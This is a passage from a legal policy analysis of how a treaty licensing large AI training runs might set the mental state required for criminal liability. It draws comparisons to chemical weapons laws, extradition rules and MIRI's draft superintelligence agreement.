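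Penalties may not deter state-backed developers at all. A government that wants a model can reimburse the company for its fine and refuse to extradite its executives. Replacing a willfulness requirement with strict liability makes no difference if no court can enforce the judgment. Limiting the supply of chips might still slow these developers down.

Deterrence is also weak in a race, because a developer that waits for a license may lose its lead. Suppose each month of delay costs it $200 million. It would then save $600 million by breaking the law instead of waiting for a three-month license review. At the assumed rates of detection and proof, deterring it would take a fine of more than $1.2 billion under strict liability, $3 billion if prosecutors must prove knowledge, and $6 billion if they must prove willfulness. Cutting the review to one month would reduce these fines by two-thirds,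 but officials would have less time to find dangers.

A developer also has more to lose by waiting if it suspects that competitors are already training without licenses, so one undetected violation can lead to others. If its executives believe that the first company to build a more powerful model will dominate the industry, they may accept any fine and even some risk of prison. Officials would then have to find and stop the training run before it finished.

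## How far national laws under one treaty may differ

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a license in one country can rent chips in another. A treaty can make this harder by committing every member to ban unlicensed training. But members' laws may still differ in what prosecutors must prove about the defendant's state of mind, so negotiators have to decide whether the treaty should set a single standard for this.

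### Treaties that leave the mental state open

Nonproliferation agreements usually don't specify what mental state a crime requires. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which extends the treaty's bans to people and companies, calls for "enacting penal legislation with respect to such activity" but doesn't mention knowledge, intent or negligence.

The legislation may not even have to be criminal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, accepted administrative penalties as well as criminal ones in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998). The German government, however, stated in its implementing bill, the Bundestag's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), that Article VII obliged Germany to make certain violations crimes.

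The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) offers governments sample clauses with a blank marked "[level of intent]". A footnote gives examples of how to fill it, from "intentionally" to "with gross negligence". The same blank appears in the kit's offense of failing to comply with a licensing regime, the clause closest to the model offense.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) leaves national laws just as much room to differ. It requires all UN members to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against terrorists and other non-state groups making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For breaches of export controls, it allows "criminal or civil penalties".

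This omission matters less for chemical weapons than it would for AI training. Under the Convention, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The definition therefore already depends partly on intent, whereas a training run of 1.1×10^26 operations is over the compute threshold whatever its developer intended.

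### Four chemical weapons laws

The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, punishable by a prison sentence of any length. The government can instead seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 on a lower standard of proof. But the civil penalty applies to violations of the same section, so the government still has to show that the defendant acted knowingly.

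Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows life imprisonment for developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using a chemical weapon. A person accused of using, possessing or transferring one has a defense if he proves that he neither knew nor suspected what it was and had no reason to suspect, or if he reported it as soon as reasonably practicable after he first knew or suspected. Neither defense covers development or production, presumably because someone who makes a chemical weapon can be expected to know what it is. Making the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes without a license carries only a fine.

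Germany punishes carelessness directly. In a 2002 translation of its *War Weapons Control Act*, intentionally producing a chemical weapon carries at least two years in prison, except in less serious cases, and doing so negligently carries up to three years or a fine. The act also has an offense much like unlicensed training. Producing war weapons without a license carries one to five years, or up to two years or a fine if the producer was only negligent. (Germany last amended the act, the *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (1961), in February 2025, so some details may have changed.)

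When an Australian federal offense doesn't specify a mental state, the federal Criminal Code requires that the defendant intended the conduct and was at least reckless about the relevant circumstances. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* similarly punishes anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses riot control agents as a method of warfare.

Suppose a warehouse owner stores a drum for a customer and carelessly overlooks a warning label. The drum contains a chemical weapon.

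| Country | Is the careless warehouse owner guilty? | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, because he didn't know | None |
| United Kingdom | Probably, because the label gave him reason to suspect | Life |
| Germany | Yes, of the negligent offense | Three years |
| Australia | No, unless he saw the risk and ignored it | None for carelessness alone |

All four countries can say they have done what Article VII requires. A similar AI treaty would let national laws differ just as widely in how they treat a developer that miscalculated its compute.

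### Instruments that set a standard

The UN's 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism covers a person who "unlawfully and wilfully" provides or collects funds, intending or knowing that someone will use them for terrorism. Its members therefore have to punish people who know where the money is going, but need not punish careless donors. Even this wording may not produce uniform laws. An American court could take "wilfully" to mean that the donor must know the conduct is illegal, as in *Bryan*, while a court elsewhere might take it to mean only "deliberately".

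The UN Convention against Corruption (2003) also allows courts to infer knowledge, intent or purpose from "objective factual circumstances". A similar rule for AI would let a court infer from chip bookings and budget approvals that a developer knew its total training compute. Prosecutors would still have to prove the same mental state, but a member state would find it harder to protect its companies by demanding a confession or an incriminating email.

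The European Union's 2024 directive on sanctions violations sets a lower fault requirement for more dangerous goods. Member states must treat most intentional violations as crimes. For trade in military goods and listed dual-use items (civilian goods with military uses), they must also criminalize violations committed through serious negligence. Because these are minimum rules, a member state can punish negligence more widely. The directive is a useful model for AI, although a treaty between the United States and China would have no legislature or court like the EU's to hold the parties to the rules.

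### Moving the run to a lenient state

At the conviction rates in the earlier deterrence example, a $100 million fine gives an expected penalty of $50 million in a strict liability state and $10 million in a willfulness state. A developer that can rent chips in either state would save $40 million on average by choosing the willfulness state, minus the cost of moving.

But inspection may matter more than the mental state the law requires. A strict liability country that detects only 5 percent of unlicensed runs imposes an expected penalty of $5 million, so it is even more attractive to unlicensed developers than the willfulness country. A treaty that set one mental state for all members but let them neglect their audits would leave most of the problem unsolved.

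The Chemical Weapons Convention partly deals with relocation by requiring members to apply their criminal laws to their own nationals abroad. But this requirement covers only individuals, so an AI company could avoid a similar rule by setting up a foreign subsidiary staffed with foreign engineers. An AI treaty should therefore also make each member responsible for companies that its own companies control.

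Members may be slow to pass such laws. Eighteen months after the Convention took effect, only 40 of 119 members had reported their implementing measures to the OPCW, and only 18 of the laws it had reviewed covered nationals abroad. By July 2012, according to OPCW figures, 70 percent of member states had penalties, but only 47 percent had laws covering every key area. The main problem for many members was the lack of an adequate law.

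### When extradition fails

If an executive runs an unlicensed project and then goes home to another country, prosecutors may need to extradite her. Most extradition arrangements require *dual criminality*, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In *Collins v. Loisel* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the two crimes can differ in name and scope as long as both countries punish the particular act charged.

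A difference in what makes conduct criminal can still defeat an extradition request. American prosecutors accused Ian Norris, the former head of the British company Morgan Crucible, of fixing prices. In 2008 the House of Lords blocked his extradition on that charge because, at the time of the alleged conduct, price-fixing was not a crime in Britain without an added element such as fraud or intimidation. Britain eventually extradited him on charges of obstructing justice.

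Suppose a country that imprisons people for negligent unlicensed training requests the extradition of the head of each of the four test developers. If the court compares mental states as well as acts, the result depends on the mental state required by the law of the country that receives the request.

| Developer | Requested country requires knowledge of the facts | Requested country requires willfulness |
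|---|---|---|
| Defiant | Extradition possible | Extradition possible |
| Unaware | Extradition possible | Refused |
| Miscalculating | Refused | Refused |
| Unmeasuring | Possible if willful blindness counts as knowledge | Possible on the same condition |

Differences between national mental-state requirements therefore do little to protect a developer that openly defied the law, provided the request describes the evidence of what the developer knew. They mainly protect the trading firm and the developer that miscalculated, which are less urgent cases.

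Differences in penalties can also obstruct cooperation between members. Extradition treaties commonly cover only crimes that carry a possible sentence of at least a year in both countries, so a member that punished unlicensed training only with fines could become a refuge even for the defiant developer's chief executive. The OPCW warned that mismatched penalties could also block other legal assistance, such as handing over documents. In an AI case, these might include a cloud provider's logs, and prosecutors may be unable to prove the total compute used without them.

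A country that refuses to extradite someone is generally expected to prosecute her itself. But if it refused because her conduct isn't a crime there, it has nothing to charge her with.

### Disputes over compliance

Suppose one member requires proof of willfulness and has never convicted anyone. Its rivals complain that the law is a sham, and it answers that its developers all have licenses. If the treaty doesn't specify a mental state, the member has complied with it.

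The OPCW held that compliance "can only be measured by effect", and that a state can't use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Measuring by effect works well when inspectors find a chemical stockpile, but less well for deterrence, because a country with no convictions may have either a very effective law or a useless one. If the treaty set a written minimum for national laws, other members could check each country's statute against it.

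### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed published proposal for such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

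Article IV would require members to "ban and prohibit" runs above the limit, but it doesn't specify a penalty or a mental state. A member that discovered such a run would have to halt it and report it to the agreement's technical body. Article IX, which covers banned and controlled research, would require penalties that are proportionate and strong enough to deter, but it doesn't specify a mental state either. Negotiators should extend the duty to penalize to training runs, since a country could otherwise argue that a ban with no penalty satisfied Article IV.

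The low thresholds make the mental state more important. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations. At $2 an hour for each chip, that run would cost about $5,600, compared with $56 million for the miscalculating developer's booking. MIRI's *Summary* likens a cluster of 16 such chips to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Frontier developers have lawyers and compute planners, which helps justify holding them strictly liable, but a graduate student with a $5,600 budget may have neither. Scher and colleagues think hobbyists wouldn't cross the line by accident. That may be true, but a small laboratory plausibly could. At 10^22 operations, a prison sentence should require proof that the person knew the run needed approval.

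In an emergency, the technical body's director could also change the thresholds immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. If a country's criminal law adopted each change automatically, a lawful run could become a crime as soon as the thresholds changed. A member could avoid this by using the new thresholds to order runs halted, and applying criminal penalties only to developers that had received such an order or had reasonable time to learn of the change.

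The draft comes closest to addressing a developer's state of mind in Article II, under which unauthorized AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This assumption is useful between governments because Article XII would let members act against activities aimed at superintelligence, with military action as a last resort, and they would not have to prove what another government or company wanted. In a criminal trial the assumption would be indefensible, because it would attribute that aim even to a developer who exceeded the limits because its chips ran faster than expected.

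In the annotated treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to Article IX suggest that governments explore a more drastic step, extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Scher and colleagues' version includes the same note.

"Deliberately seeks" is a demanding standard that would exclude the trading firm, the miscalculating developer, and probably the defiant developer too if its chief executive only wanted a better product. Depending on how a court read "at the expense of", it might even exclude a researcher who tried to build superintelligence but believed it would benefit humanity. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, crimes against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on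 civilians, and the accused must know of the attack. Training a model doesn't fit that definition, so governments would have to amend the definition. They would also have to keep the Article II assumption out of the new crime, because it could make a spreadsheet error count as evidence of a crime against humanity.

The suggestion is tentative, and If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law". The suggested offense would make more sense as an addition for the worst cases than as a substitute for ordinary national crimes.

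### Three treaty clauses

Negotiators could choose among clauses like these:

- **Silence:** Each member shall prohibit unlicensed training above the threshold and enact penal legislation against it.
- **Minimum standard:** Each member shall make it a crime, punishable by at least three years in prison at the maximum, to train above the threshold while knowing that no license covers the run and knowing of, or consciously disregarding, a substantial risk that it will exceed the threshold. No member may require proof that the defendant knew the law. Members may also punish less blameworthy conduct.
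- **Full harmonization:** Each member shall punish unlicensed training if, and only if, the defendant had the mental state defined in this treaty, and shall apply the penalties listed in the annex.

The argument for leaving the required mental state out of the treaty is that criminal law is central to a country's sovereignty. Each country's legislature and courts have worked out for themselves when the state may imprison someone. Canada, for example, forbids prison for absolute liability, while the United States already requires willfulness for export crimes and might want to require it for unlicensed training too. A treaty that conflicted with a member's constitution would be hard to ratify and harder to enforce. Leaving the standard open also lets countries try different ones and learn which work.

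The argument against letting national laws differ is that a lenient country can free-ride on stricter ones, attracting data centers and developers while the danger from an unlicensed model falls on everybody. Other governments may then weaken their own laws to keep their companies at home. Scher and colleagues make a broader version of this argument about halting AI development, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate concerns a country with no restrictions, so it is much weaker evidence about a country that bans unlicensed training but requires proof of willfulness. Still, a willfulness requirement combined with weak inspections could have nearly the same effect as no ban.

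Even full harmonization would leave some gaps, because the same words mean different things in different legal systems. In German law, a person can act intentionally by recognizing that a result is possible and accepting it, which covers some of what American lawyers call recklessness. National courts can also narrow a treaty crime. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction under the chemical weapons statute for spreading chemicals on her husband's lover's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Court doubted that Congress had meant the statute to reach such a local crime. If the uniform standard were a compromise, the strictest countries would also have to weaken their laws to join.

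The minimum standard is the best of the three. It makes defiant, unaware and unmeasuring developers criminally liable in every member country, and lets each country decide how to treat honest miscalculation. Extradition matters most for these three kinds of developers, and a member that refused to extradite one could prosecute them itself. The treaty should add a rule from the UN Convention against Corruption, under which dual criminality depends on the conduct and not on what each country calls the offense.

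Members should have much less freedom over how to count compute. If one country counts the compute used to generate trial answers in reinforcement learning and another doesn't, the same run could be over the threshold in the first and under it in the second. Even if both countries required the same mental state, the second would have no unlicensed run to prosecute. The draft agreement already specifies how to count operations at different numerical precisions. A licensing treaty should set the remaining counting rules in an annex that its technical body can update with notice.
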